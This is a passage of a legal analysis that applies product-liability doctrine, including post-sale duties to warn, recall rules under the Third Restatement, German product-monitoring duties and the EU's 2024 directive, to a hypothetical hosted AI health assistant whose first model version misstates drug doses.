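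*Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), decided by the Supreme Court of Kansas, concerned a farm cultivator whose wings folded upright for transport. Ryan Patton's father bought it in 1977. In April 1990, Patton stood under a raised wing and pulled out the pin that locked it, and the wing fell on him. The manufacturer had known of similar accidents since 1983. One of its vice presidents also knew that a rival, Deere, had started a safety programme for its own cultivators, and he considered it an acceptable risk not to do the same.

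The Kansas Supreme Court, answering a question from a federal court, held that state law recognises a post-sale duty to warn under certain conditions. The defect must have existed at manufacture, been unforeseeable at the time of sale, and threaten life, and the manufacturer must be able to identify or trace the buyers readily. The manufacturer gets a reasonable time to issue the warning. The court listed eight factors to weigh, including the number of people affected, the cost of finding them, and whether the manufacturer has a continuing relationship with them. It did not require manufacturers to tell past customers about every improvement in safety technology. In 1994 a jury assigned 76 percent of the fault to TIC United, of which Wil-Rich was a division, according to a later opinion in the case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas.

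Another farmer, Leo Lovick, was working with a Wil-Rich cultivator in May 1993 when its wing fell on him. A jury awarded him and his wife $2,057,000, including $500,000 in punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. In the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), the judges confirmed that the company had a post-sale duty but ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a company must warn people once it learns that its product is dangerous, without mentioning how hard that might be. Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 cultivators, and the one that injured Lovick had changed hands at least once. The court adopted the test in section 10 of the Third Restatement. Under that section, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if all of these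 conditions hold:

- It knows, or ought to know, of a serious danger to people or property from the product.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The judge decides whether the evidence could support a duty, and the jury then normally decides whether the company behaved reasonably.

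### Applying section 10 to the dosing error

The developer has had actual knowledge since its tests on 1 June, although it could reasonably take a few days to rule out a mistake in the tests. If that took a week, the assistant would have given 350 of June's 1,500 wrong answers before a warning went out and the other 1,150 afterwards. Someone harmed on 3 June would therefore have a weak claim, and claimant 2 a much stronger one.

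The developer may argue that an error in 1 of 2,000 answers is not a substantial risk, especially when many of the errors do no harm. In Lovick's case, nine reported accidents among some 35,000 machines, or about 1 in 3,900, were enough for the claim to go to a jury. This comparison makes claimant 2's case look stronger than it is, because each of those accidents involved an injury, while most wrong doses cause none. But the assistant makes 50 such errors a day, and an overdose of some medicines can kill.

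Claimant 1 was harmed on 10 April, before the tests, and must argue that the developer should have known about the error earlier. The developer can store every question and answer, so it may have had the evidence on its own computers without realising it. A wrong dose in a stored conversation looks like a correct one until somebody checks it against a drug label, and a patient who falls ill may not connect the illness to the answer or report it. Claimant 1 would have to show that a reasonable developer of a health assistant would have checked a sample of its answers, or run the June tests, before April.

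The developer can identify users who sign in, but not everyone who uses the assistant without an account. It knows which business customers call version A, because each request includes the snapshot's identifier. The chain knows who uses the pharmacy app, but the developer does not.

It is harder to decide whether users already know of the risk, because many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The Iowa court dealt with a similar argument. Lovick admitted knowing that a wing could fall if the hydraulic system failed, but the court could not treat the danger as known to him because he did not know the system had failed. Likewise, a person who knows that chatbots make mistakes does not know that this one sometimes misstates the dose of a particular drug.

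A message in the assistant can reach active users within a day, and they can then check the dose with a pharmacist. People who asked one question and never came back are harder to reach, though the developer may have their email addresses. Writing a notice and sending it through the developer's own service would cost little compared with the harm. If 1 in 100 of June's wrong answers led to an injury costing $20,000, the total would be $300,000. The developer is likely to worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits, but a court is unlikely to accept those as reasons for staying silent.

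### States that reject or limit the duty

More than thirty states had adopted some version of a post-sale duty to warn by 2007, according to a count quoted by Smith (2013) in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, but the versions differ a great deal. The table relies mainly on the Kansas court's survey of other states, and some of these positions may have changed since 1993.

| State | Position | Version A's dosing error |
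|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Duty under section 10 | Duty likely |
| Michigan | Duty to warn promptly of a hidden, life-threatening defect found shortly after launch | Duty likely, since the developer found the error after three months |
| Kansas | Duty if the defect dates from manufacture and threatens life, and the buyers are easy to trace | Duty likely for dangerous drugs and users with accounts |
| Wisconsin | Duty for a sausage-stuffing machine, but the court was against annual warnings for old household goods | Uncertain, since the assistant is a mass-market product |
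| Pennsylvania | Duty on a helicopter maker, which a federal court declined to extend to forklifts | Duty unlikely |
| Illinois | No duty to warn because of expertise gained after the sale | Duty unlikely, unless the developer should have known at launch |

Some states have not decided whether to recognise section 10. In 2012 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to ask the parties whether New Hampshire would recognise it.

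Practical concerns explain much of this caution. The Wisconsin judges thought it unreasonable to make companies trace the owners of household goods up to 35 years old, and the federal judge in the forklift case noted that businesses often sell forklifts to one another. People don't resell accounts with a health assistant that way, and the developer still runs the model. A court in one of the stricter states could therefore accept the duty for hosted models and keep its reasons for rejecting it for other products.

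Large manufacturers can also have an advantage over small ones, because a company with millions of unknown buyers can more easily argue that tracing and warning them would cost too much. That argument is weak for a hosted model, since a message shown in the assistant costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for ten million.

### Live connections to users

Section 10 was written in the 1990s, when few manufacturers knew who owned their products. Its comments describe post-sale warnings as "invariably costly to provide" and constant monitoring of products in use as usually too burdensome. Smith, a legal scholar who writes mainly about automated vehicles, argues that connected products undermine both assumptions. A carmaker that receives data from its cars will learn of faults earlier, and it can identify and contact the drivers. As these obstacles shrink, a reasonable seller would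 warn in more cases, so the duty expands without any change in the wording of section 10.

The argument fits hosted models even better than cars, because the developer's own computers produce every answer. Older cases also support it, since the Kansas court already counted a continuing relationship with customers among its factors. Peck, in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, likewise expects connected products to change liability, and points out that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, adapted quickly to railways and cars.

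Smith also argues that subscriptions and remote updates amount to repeated sales, so courts should judge the seller by what it knew at the latest transaction, not the first. Under this view, claimant 2 would not need section 10, because the developer supplied a new answer in June while it knew of the error, which is an ordinary failure to warn at the time of sale. The post-sale duty would matter more to a person who received a wrong dose on 20 May, before the tests, and was still taking it in mid-June. By 1 June version A had given 4,600 wrong answers, and only a notice could help the people still following them.

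A duty to warn could lead developers to learn less about their users, for example by allowing anonymous use, deleting conversations every night, or selling only through hosts. Smith expects the opposite, that uncertainty about liability will push sellers to collect more information to manage their risks. Developers of hosted models have other reasons to keep accounts, such as billing, so they are unlikely to give up contact with customers entirely. But keeping people's medical questions for years in order to warn them later would put their privacy at risk, and Smith concedes that the burden of warning is small only if courts ignore that risk.

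### Developers that test and developers that don't

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers. A test that reveals a fault gives claimants evidence that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew about the fault, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Companies that make chemicals and other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators can order many of them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. The recent California and New York statutes he cites address catastrophic harms, so they would not make a developer check the doses its model recommends.

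Discovering a danger after release can trigger a developer's duty to warn. Suppose two companies sell health assistants with the same error. One company tests its assistant and finds the error on 1 June, while the other never tests. Both assistants give a wrong dose on 20 June. The first company has known about the error for 19 days, while its rival can say that it didn't know. If only actual knowledge counted, only the company that tested its product would pay.

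Section 10 reduces this problem by covering dangers that the seller reasonably should know about. The rival's customers could argue that any reasonable company would test a health assistant for dosing errors, and the first developer's tests would help them prove it. Some of the problem remains because they would still need an expert to show what such tests would have found, and because actual knowledge makes punitive damages more likely. In Lovick's case, the judges allowed the jury to consider punitive damages partly because Wil-Rich had known about accidents for years.

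A prompt warning is the developer's best protection, since section 10 imposes liability for staying silent, not for finding the fault. But a notice in June would also reach people already harmed, and claimant 1 might first learn from it that the assistant was at fault. A company might therefore prefer a quiet fix, but that is risky too. *The Risk of Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, tells manufacturers to assume that claimants will be able to find out about any post-sale safety improvement, and that a court may admit it as evidence. The record of the switch on 1 July would show claimant 2's lawyer that the developer knew how to reduce the error.

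To encourage improvements, Kansas has a statute that generally keeps them out of evidence. Its supreme court refused to read the statute as also excluding evidence of known accidents when the manufacturer had not tried to warn. A legislature could build on this by providing that a prompt safety notice cannot be used to prove a defect, which would make warning more attractive than a silent fix. People like claimant 1 would lose a useful piece of evidence, but they could still use the test results.

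Ramakrishnan proposes that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that do not hire independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough and concludes that governments must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. His account of the incentives is persuasive, but he does not measure how strongly they affect AI developers. A company that sells health advice has commercial reasons to test it, whatever negligence law requires.

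### The German duty to monitor products in use

German courts require manufacturers to look for dangers, so a company cannot excuse itself by showing that it never checked. The Federal Court of Justice developed this duty from section 823 of the Civil Code, the general provision on negligent injury. Lawyers distinguish passive monitoring (collecting and assessing complaints) from active monitoring (searching for accident reports, scientific findings and problems with similar products). How much a manufacturer must do depends on how dangerous the product is and what the monitoring would cost.

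In 1981 the court applied the duty to fungicides that no longer protected apple trees because the fungus had become resistant. A model's advice can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Suppose version A correctly tells patients in 2027 to take two tablets of a drug, and in January 2028 the drug's maker doubles the strength of each tablet. The Kansas rule would probably not apply, because it covers defects that date from manufacture, and the advice was correct when the developer released the model. In Germany, a claimant could argue that the developer should have followed changes to drug labels and warned its users.

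In 1986 the court extended the duty to dangers that arise when people combine a product with another company's accessories. A motorcyclist had died on a Honda fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. An AI developer might similarly have to monitor how its model behaves inside other companies' apps. If it hears of overdoses among the pharmacy app's users, it should find out whether its model caused them, even if the chain wrote the system prompt.

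The EU's 2024 directive leaves national claims based on fault in place, so German claimants can use the monitoring duty alongside it. The duty partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection, because a company that avoids testing breaches it. But companies still have some incentive to avoid testing, since a court can more easily see that a company ignored a test result than that it ran too few tests.

### Warnings that people ignore

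A developer that sent a notice about every error it found would soon train its users to ignore the notices. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Clinicians have professional reasons to read such alerts, so chatbot users are unlikely to pay more attention to theirs.

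This is a good argument against announcing every change, as Ferrario and Hatherley also concluded, but section 10 does not require that. It covers substantial risks of harm, and the Kansas judges excluded improvements that merely bring a product up to date. DeepSeek's change log for its ten changes to the model behind "deepseek-chat" lists better scores and new features but no dangers, so nothing in it would call for a safety warning.

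Developers can also avoid unnecessary warnings by sending them only to the people affected. Version A answered 12.2 million questions through the assistant between March and June, 6,100 of them wrongly. If the developer kept the conversations, it could put the same questions to version B in July and compare the doses. If the old errors remaining in version B are among those that version A made, the comparison would find about 5,500 of the 6,100 wrong answers and miss about 600. It would also flag about 1,200 correct answers because version B gets a child's dose wrong. The developer could then send about 6,700 messages, about four in five of them to people who had received a wrong dose. Having a pharmacist check the disputed answers first would remove most of the false alarms and reveal version B's new error before it harmed claimant 3.

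A claimant must normally prove that a warning would have prevented the injury. Wil-Rich argued that Lovick had admitted making no effort to read the other warnings on the cultivator. The Iowa judges still left the question to the jury, noting expert testimony that a conspicuous warning in the right place would have given Lovick a chance to read it. Courts in some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the company proves otherwise. Jacobson (2022) writes that this "all but eliminates" the claimant's burden on causation, although the Third Restatement dropped the presumption. The presumption would help someone like claimant 2, who can't easily prove what they would have done with a warning they never received.

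### After the model is retired

People may keep using a model's answers after the developer retires the model. Someone who asked it about a short course of antibiotics will have finished the course within weeks, but someone who copied its schedule for a blood-pressure drug onto a card may still be following it two years later.

The closest American precedent on a company that has given up its product is the Supreme Court of California's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). Novartis had sold its rights to Brethine, the brand-name version of terbutaline, an asthma drug that doctors also used to delay premature labour. Six years later, a woman pregnant with twins took a generic version made by another company. The twins later claimed that the drug had caused their autism, and that the label should have warned of the risk to unborn children while Novartis still controlled it.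 Novartis asked the court to dismiss the case. According to FDLI's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018), it argued that it had not made the drug the mother took and could no longer change the label.

All seven judges agreed that the maker of a brand-name drug owes a duty to people who take generic copies. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the majority reasoned that federal law gave the brand-name manufacturer control of the label that generic copies had to carry. By four votes to three, the court also held that selling the rights did not end Novartis's liability for injuries foreseeably caused by faults that were in the label before the sale. According to Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale*, the dissenting judges warned of "liability in perpetuity". The court was deciding whether the twins could bring their claim and did not rule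 on whether the drug had caused their condition.

The developer in the worked example retires version A on 1 February 2028. Suppose a patient falls ill in May 2028 after following a schedule that version A gave in January. The developer could argue, as Novartis did, that it no longer controls the product. Under the California court's reasoning, that would not excuse its failure to warn between June 2027 and January 2028, when it knew about the error and was still supplying the model. The developer's argument is also weaker than Novartis's, because a company can still email its former users after retiring a model.

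The law is less clear if the developer first discovers an error after retirement, perhaps while testing the stored weights for research. The California decision would give the patient little help, because it covers faults in a warning that the company could have corrected while it controlled the label. Section 10 might help, because it has no time limit. The lack of a limit troubled its drafters. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes them describing post-sale warnings as "probably the most expansive area in the law of products". The four conditions would limit the duty over time, as users close their accounts, the developer deletes old conversations, and fewer people rely on the answers. A developer should still warn about a fault in a long-term dosing schedule discovered a month after retirement, but rarely about a wrong antibiotic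 dose discovered after three years.

The duty is also stronger when a host is still selling the retired model, because the model may be giving new wrong answers every day. The developer should then warn the host and ask it to tell its customers. Smith notes that a post-sale warning claim may also let an injured person avoid the limit in some states that bars product claims a fixed number of years after the sale. The manufacturer in Patton's case invoked a ten-year limit in Kansas, but the state supreme court left that question to the federal court.

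### What a notice should contain and who should receive it

Section 10 does not prescribe the contents of a warning. A user should be able to tell from it whether they are at risk and what to do. For version A's error, an adequate notice would give at least the following details:

- the product name that users saw, the snapshot's identifier and the dates when the assistant used it
- the medicines and kinds of question affected, and whether the wrong doses were too high or too low
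- how serious the possible harm is
- what to do now, such as checking the dose with a pharmacist before changing it
- whether the developer has fixed the error, and any new problems it has found in the replacement

A line in the release notes about "improved accuracy for health questions" would not be enough because, though true, it would give a person on the wrong dose no reason to check their dose. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation bars recall notices from using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary" that make a danger seem smaller. Developers could adopt the same rule for warnings about AI models. A public post, like the one OpenAI published after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, also helps but will mostly reach people who already follow the company's news.

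The developer should contact users of its own assistant directly. For the pharmacy app, it can usually rely on the chain, which can message its customers in the app. The Kansas court accepted that warning a distributor or retailer may sometimes be enough. The Michigan court, however, held that a jury could find General Motors negligent for failing to warn car buyers, even though it had warned its dealers. A developer that relies on deployers should therefore give them the full details, allow them to publish those details, and ask them to confirm that they have told their users. Once the chain receives the notice, it has its own duty to warn as the seller of the app.

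A warning to the chain in June 2027 would strengthen the developer's defence against a negligence claim by claimant 4, who received a wrong dose through the app in December. The warning might not help in the EU, where the 2024 directive makes the developer liable even without fault.

The duty can also protect people who never used the assistant. Comstock didn't own the Buick, and the twins in California never chose to take terbutaline. A child given too much medicine because a parent followed version B's answer can likewise argue that the developer should have warned the parent.

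Sometimes a warning does not work. In December 2027, six months after the tests, the developer can see from its records that the pharmacy app is still sending questions to version A. It could send the chain another notice or stop serving version A. American courts consider the second step separately under section 11 of the Restatement, and Germany's highest civil court considered it in a case about hospital beds.

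## Whether a developer must fix or withdraw a dangerous version

If the developer had stopped serving version A in the summer of 2027, the pharmacy app could not have used it to give claimant 4 a wrong dose in December. A warning to the pharmacy chain protects patients only if the chain acts on it. Yet hardly any American courts require a company to recall a product, though many recognise a post-sale duty to warn.

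In a recall, a company takes back, repairs or disables products that people are already using. Customers of a hosted model have no copies to return, so the developer recalls a snapshot by making sure that nobody can still get the dangerous answers from it, including customers whose software requests it by its fixed identifier.

| Measure | Effect on version A's dosing error |
|---|---|
| Warning | Version A keeps giving wrong doses, but users and deployers know to check them |
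| Restriction | Version A keeps running, but a filter refuses questions about the affected medicines |
| Repair behind the alias | The assistant's users get version B, while the pharmacy app still gets version A |
| Rollback | The alias returns to an earlier snapshot, which is impossible here because version A was the first |
| Recall | Nobody can get the faulty answers, through either the alias or the fixed identifier |
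| Ordinary retirement | Nobody can use version A after a date that the developer chose for business reasons |

Retiring version A on 1 February 2028 ended the error in the pharmacy app, eight months after the tests. But a developer usually retires a model because it costs too much to run or few customers still want it, and the announcement is written accordingly. A patient who hears only that version A has been retired has no reason to check a dose.

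### The rule in section 11

The Third Restatement deals with recalls in section 11. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to recall a product only if both of these conditions hold:

- A government directive, issued under a statute or regulation, specifically requires the recall, or the seller starts one without such an order.
- The seller does not act as a reasonable person would in recalling the product.

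A company that has not been ordered to carry out a recall is not liable for failing to start one, however easy it would have been, but it is liable if it starts one and does it carelessly. One reason for the difference is that people who hear of a recall may assume the company has dealt with the danger and stop looking out for it.

Bexis, who writes about drug and medical device litigation from the defence side, lists decisions against a general duty to recall under the laws of more than thirty states. The products in these cases include forklifts, motorcycles, a toaster and a crossbow. In *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), for example, New York's highest court saw no need for such a duty because the claimant argued that the company should have recalled a lift for the same reasons it should not have sold it.

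Claimant 4 could invoke the rule on careless recalls. The developer moved the assistant's users off version A on 1 July because of the dosing error, so it arguably began a recall but left out the customers who used the fixed identifier. A Texas court accepted a similar argument in *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979). The company had built a helicopter in 1961 with tail rotor blades that met the standards of the time, and in 1968 it decided to replace them with a safer system. The old blades failed in 1975. The court held that because the company had taken on the task of replacing the blades, it had to finish it by reasonable means.

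The developer would reply that it undertook nothing, because it released an update without announcing anything. That reply works better for a silent update than for an open one, which is a weakness of section 11. A developer that tells its customers "we are withdrawing this version because it misstates doses" has clearly started a recall and must complete it with care, but one that makes the same change without explanation can deny that it started a recall.

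### A press brake in Michigan

In May 1986, Michael Gregory, a sheet metal worker, was using a press brake, a machine that bends metal when the operator presses a foot pedal. He rested his left hand on the machine as he bent to pick up a piece of metal, and his foot pressed the pedal. The machine crushed his thumb, which surgeons later amputated. Gregory argued that the manufacturer, Cincinnati Incorporated, should have fitted guards when it built the machine in 1964 and that it had a continuing duty to repair or recall it. The trial judge told the jurors that a manufacturer that learns of a design defect after the sale must take reasonable action to correct it. The jury awarded Gregory $1 million after a deduction for his own carelessness.

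In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court rejected a continuing duty to recall or upgrade old machines and ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that if the machine's design was defective in 1964, Gregory could recover in full for that defect, so a recall duty would only add evidence from later years. He had shown the jurors workplace safety rules from 1971 and sensors that reached the American market after 1964, and they might have judged the 1964 design by those standards. If the design was acceptable in 1964, a duty to keep upgrading old machines would discourage companies from inventing safer ones. The majority also thought legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide on recalls.

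The court left room for a duty where the manufacturer has taken it on or has a "controlling relationship" with the product's owner. Its example was *Noel v. United Aircraft* (1964), in which an aircraft company had agreed to examine an airliner already in service. Cincinnati had made two service calls in twenty years and sent about thirty mailings on updates and safety equipment. This was not enough to create a duty, and Cincinnati had never regained control of the machine.

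The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it. It runs version A on its own computers every time the pharmacy app sends a question, and the chain cannot repair the model. If any commercial relationship is "controlling" in the Michigan court's sense, this one should be. But the judges meant the exception for extraordinary cases, and most of the examples they cited came from aviation.

The opinion also discussed *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), in which a woman alleged that an intrauterine contraceptive had made her infertile. A federal court in Minnesota suggested that a company might have to recall a product if it knew of the problem, kept selling the product and already had a duty to warn. That situation closely resembles the developer's position after 1 June. However, the case is weak authority, because other federal courts in Minnesota have since declined to recognise a duty to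 recall.

### Hospital beds in Germany

By the 1990s, several German courts had accepted that a manufacturer might have to recall a dangerous product, according to the article *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*. The Federal Court of Justice first ruled on the substance of the issue in December 2008, in a case about beds for people receiving care at home.

A care insurance fund had supplied its members with beds whose design faults could cause fires or trap the people lying in them. When the manufacturer refused to pay for improvements, the fund had the beds refitted and sued for the cost. According to DGUV (2009), the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the court rejected the claim. The court agreed that the manufacturer had to counter the danger to life and health, particularly since the fault was in the design, not just in a few badly made beds. But the fund knew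 about the danger and how to remove it, and social insurance law obliged it to give its members safe equipment. Since the court could expect it to do so, the patients did not need the manufacturer to refit the beds.

The developer would compare the pharmacy chain to the insurance fund because the chain, once warned, can change one identifier in its software and has its own duties to its customers. The comparison fails if the developer never told the chain about the error, since the fund had full information. It is also weak if the chain did nothing for six months after a warning, because the German judges relied on the fund acting on what it knew. By December the developer's own records would show that patients were still at risk.

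### Whether the reasons hold when one switch reaches every user

The Restatement warns that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement triggered a recall. A maker of press brakes would have to trace machines sold decades earlier, send technicians to them or pay for replacements, and then raise its prices. The developer of a hosted model, however, can move every user of version A with one change on its own computers. Its customers bear most of the remaining cost because they must test their apps with the new version. A court can estimate that cost much more easily than the cost of finding thousands of old machines. The Restatement's argument about recall costs still applies to downloaded weights, which the developer can neither trace nor switch off.

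Courts also defer to agencies, which can study a product's effects on everyone who uses it. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), California's highest court refused to hold a company liable for keeping an over-the-counter medicine on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had considered the evidence and concluded that warnings were enough until further studies were complete. No American agency has a comparable programme for examining and recalling general-purpose AI models, so leaving the decision to regulators in practice leaves it to the developer alone.

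Courts are at a disadvantage, though, because a trial focuses on one injured person. Jurors who meet a patient harmed by version A will not meet the users whom an abrupt withdrawal or a switch to version B would have harmed. An agency could compare all three groups. A developer that has tested both versions can present the comparison to a jury, but it will choose what to include.

A duty to fix or withdraw a dangerous version could discourage improvements if releasing a better model were enough to trigger it. Developers release better models every few months, and none could safely keep selling an older snapshot if each release made its predecessors unlawful. A duty triggered only when the developer discovers a serious danger would avoid most of this problem. If the developer learned that version A misstates doses, it would have to act whether or not version B existed.

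The argument that a recall duty adds nothing is weakest for hosted models, because it assumes that the injury comes from a product sold once, years earlier. Suppose that in March 2027 nobody could build a health assistant with fewer errors than version A. A court might find that version A was not defective at launch under a test that weighs risks against available alternatives. By December, the developer was still supplying version A although a version with a tenth of the errors was available. If each answer is a new supply, claimant 4 can bring an ordinary defect claim over the December answer and does not need a recall duty. If the only supply was when the chain signed up, section 11 may leave claimant 4 without a remedy for the months of delay.

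Section 11 protects sellers of products, but OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is not a product. A developer that wins that argument cannot easily rely on section 11, and the court would then have to ask under general negligence law whether a careful company would have kept the service running unchanged.

### The EU's rule on missing updates

The EU's 2024 directive does not order recalls, but it makes a manufacturer liable for more of the consequences if it leaves a dangerous version in use. As in claimant 3's case, Article 11(2) stops a manufacturer from arguing under Article 11(1)(c) that a defect in software under its control arose after launch. The same rule applies when the defect comes from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety.

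Claimant 4 barely needs this provision, because version A misstated doses from the first day. The provision matters for advice that becomes dangerous later, such as version A's two-tablet dose once the drug's maker has doubled the strength of each tablet. A court that followed *Gregory* and treated the launch as the only sale would find nothing wrong with the version of March 2027. Under the directive, a patient who took a double dose could argue that the assistant no longer offered the safety that people are entitled to expect. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the fault arose later, because it could have updated the model and did not. It may still leave version A unchanged, but it must compensate the people this injures.

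Two other provisions affect a developer's decision to withdraw a version. Under Article 7(3), releasing a better version B does not by itself make version A defective. But Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to consider any recall or other relevant safety intervention by an authority or a company in the supply chain. Openly withdrawing version A would therefore give claimants evidence, as a safety notice can. Silently switching the alias would do the same once claimants learned the reason for it, and every week of delay in withdrawing version A could add new victims.

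### Recalls by software in the car industry

Officials applying American car law have already had to decide whether a repair that nobody sees counts as a recall. The federal Safety Act requires a manufacturer to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of any safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect.

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update over the internet to help Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, warn the driver and change speed. At the time, regulators were investigating a series of crashes in which Teslas had steered themselves into parked vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any manufacturer using such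 an update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice.

The agency asked Tesla whether it intended to file one for this update and, if not, for its technical or legal reasons. It also asked for the date, description and identifier of every release, including those in "shadow mode", in which software runs in a car without controlling it. For each crash already under investigation, Tesla had to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. Tesla had until 1 November to reply and faced penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day if it failed to answer fully.

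Tesla could avoid a recall notice only if the update improved a car that was already safe enough. A company therefore has a strong incentive to describe a fix that way. NHTSA could challenge the description because it knew about the crashes and had the power to demand records. An AI developer that describes a fix for dangerous medical advice as a general quality improvement faces no such routine check.

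Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, files recall notices for faults it repairs with software. The table shows one from December 2025 and two from 2026.

| Fault | Vehicles | Software affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Fifth-generation system, before the release of 5 November 2025 | All vehicles updated before the report |
| Driving into standing water on faster roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems | Interim limits by 20 April, with the final repair still in development |
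| Entering closed freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Fifth-generation system | Updates from 16 June |

Waymo owns all the taxis covered by the school bus recall, and every one already had the new software when Waymo reported the fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No owner had to do anything, so the notice was mainly useful as a public record of the fault and the software that had it. itsrecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2025), a copy of the notice, identifies that software as any version before a dated release. An earlier Waymo recall likewise covered software from before 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo submitted that report in May 2025, six months after the release that fixed the fault, but a person hurt in October 2024 could still use it to establish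 that the car was running affected software.

NHTSA's letters acknowledging the two 2026 recalls describe the product less precisely, by the generation of the driving system and the number of vehicles (NHTSA, 2026, for the flooding recall; NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026, for the other). A generation can include many software releases. The equivalent for an AI model would be a notice that named the assistant but not the snapshot, so a patient could not tell whether an answer from June came from the faulty version.

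A company can also reduce a danger before it has a full repair, as the flooding recall shows. Fox 32 Chicago's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* reports that, as an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. The developer of the health assistant could have done something similar on 1 June by blocking the affected questions. Blocking all questions about doses for the month would have prevented 1,500 wrong answers but refused 3 million questions, nearly all of which version A would have answered correctly. If the tests had traced the error to medicines that account for 2% of questions, a filter could have refused only those 2,000 questions a day and still prevented all 50 daily errors.

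If the car rule had applied to the developer, it would have had to file a notice by 8 June 2027, twelve days before Claimant 2 received a wrong dose. The car industry's experience therefore undermines the argument that recalls cost too much when a company can repair products remotely. It also supports the drafters of section 11 in one respect, because Congress created the duty and gave an agency the means to enforce it.

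Waymo's recalls are simpler than a model recall would be because Waymo owns the cars, so nobody can insist on keeping the old software. A model developer's business customers may want to keep the old version.

### Holding back a safer version

The developer may already have had version B, or something close to it, in June, while the public still used version A. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court decided a claim of this kind about two HIV drugs in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*.

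Gilead began selling the drug TDF in 2001. It tested a related drug, TAF, in a two-week trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval for it in 2015. Patients who had taken TDF and suffered kidney, bone or tooth injuries alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and delayed it to profit from its patent on TDF. Gilead denied knowing this. The patients did not argue that TDF was defective. A lower court let their negligence claim proceed, but the state supreme court reversed and ordered judgment for Gilead. Five justices held that a drug company owes the users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to bring a possibly safer one to market. The chief justice agreed with the result, and one justice dissented.

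The majority reasoned that a company cannot know from early trials that a new drug is safer. TAF might have failed in larger trials, the FDA might have rejected it, or doctors might have preferred TDF for some patients, as some doctors still do. Gilead had estimated that further trials and approval would cost about $100 million. The judges also feared that companies would stop testing backup drugs if early results could later become evidence against them.

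Several of these reasons are weaker for a health assistant. No agency has to approve version B before the developer can release it, and doctors do not choose which version a patient's app uses. The developer can run both versions on the same 100,000 questions in a day and compare the errors. But testing before release may not find every error, as version B's unnoticed error on children's doses shows. The fear that liability would discourage testing also applies to AI developers.

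The California Supreme Court did not decide whether companies outside the drug industry owe such a duty. It said it finds moral blame where a company knows of a hidden danger and does not take reasonable steps against it, which describes the developer in June. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) adds that the case did not squarely resolve claims over delays in selling an alternative that regulators have already approved. The law firm, which represented industry groups on Gilead's side, still expects such claims to face serious obstacles.

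Claimant 2 would do better to argue that version A was defective, which Gilead's patients did not do. The court confirmed that an injured person can still use a safer alternative design to prove negligent design. If version B was unfinished in June, the developer can compare it to TAF in 2004. That comparison does not help against claimant 4, because version B had been public for five months by December.

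### How long version A could stay available

The pharmacy chain has a good reason to stay on version A, since an update could introduce errors it hasn't tested for. The developer may also have promised in its contract to keep version A available until a certain date. If the developer withdraws it early, the chain can have a claim for its costs, but the patients who use the app never agreed to accept the risk in exchange for stability. Developers can avoid this conflict by reserving the right to withdraw a version early for safety reasons.

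Suppose the app receives 10,000 questions about doses a day and version A gets 5 of them wrong. During a 30-day test of version B starting on 1 July, version A would have given 150 wrong answers. By the end of November, it had given 765 wrong answers through the app since the switch, while version B would have given about 230.

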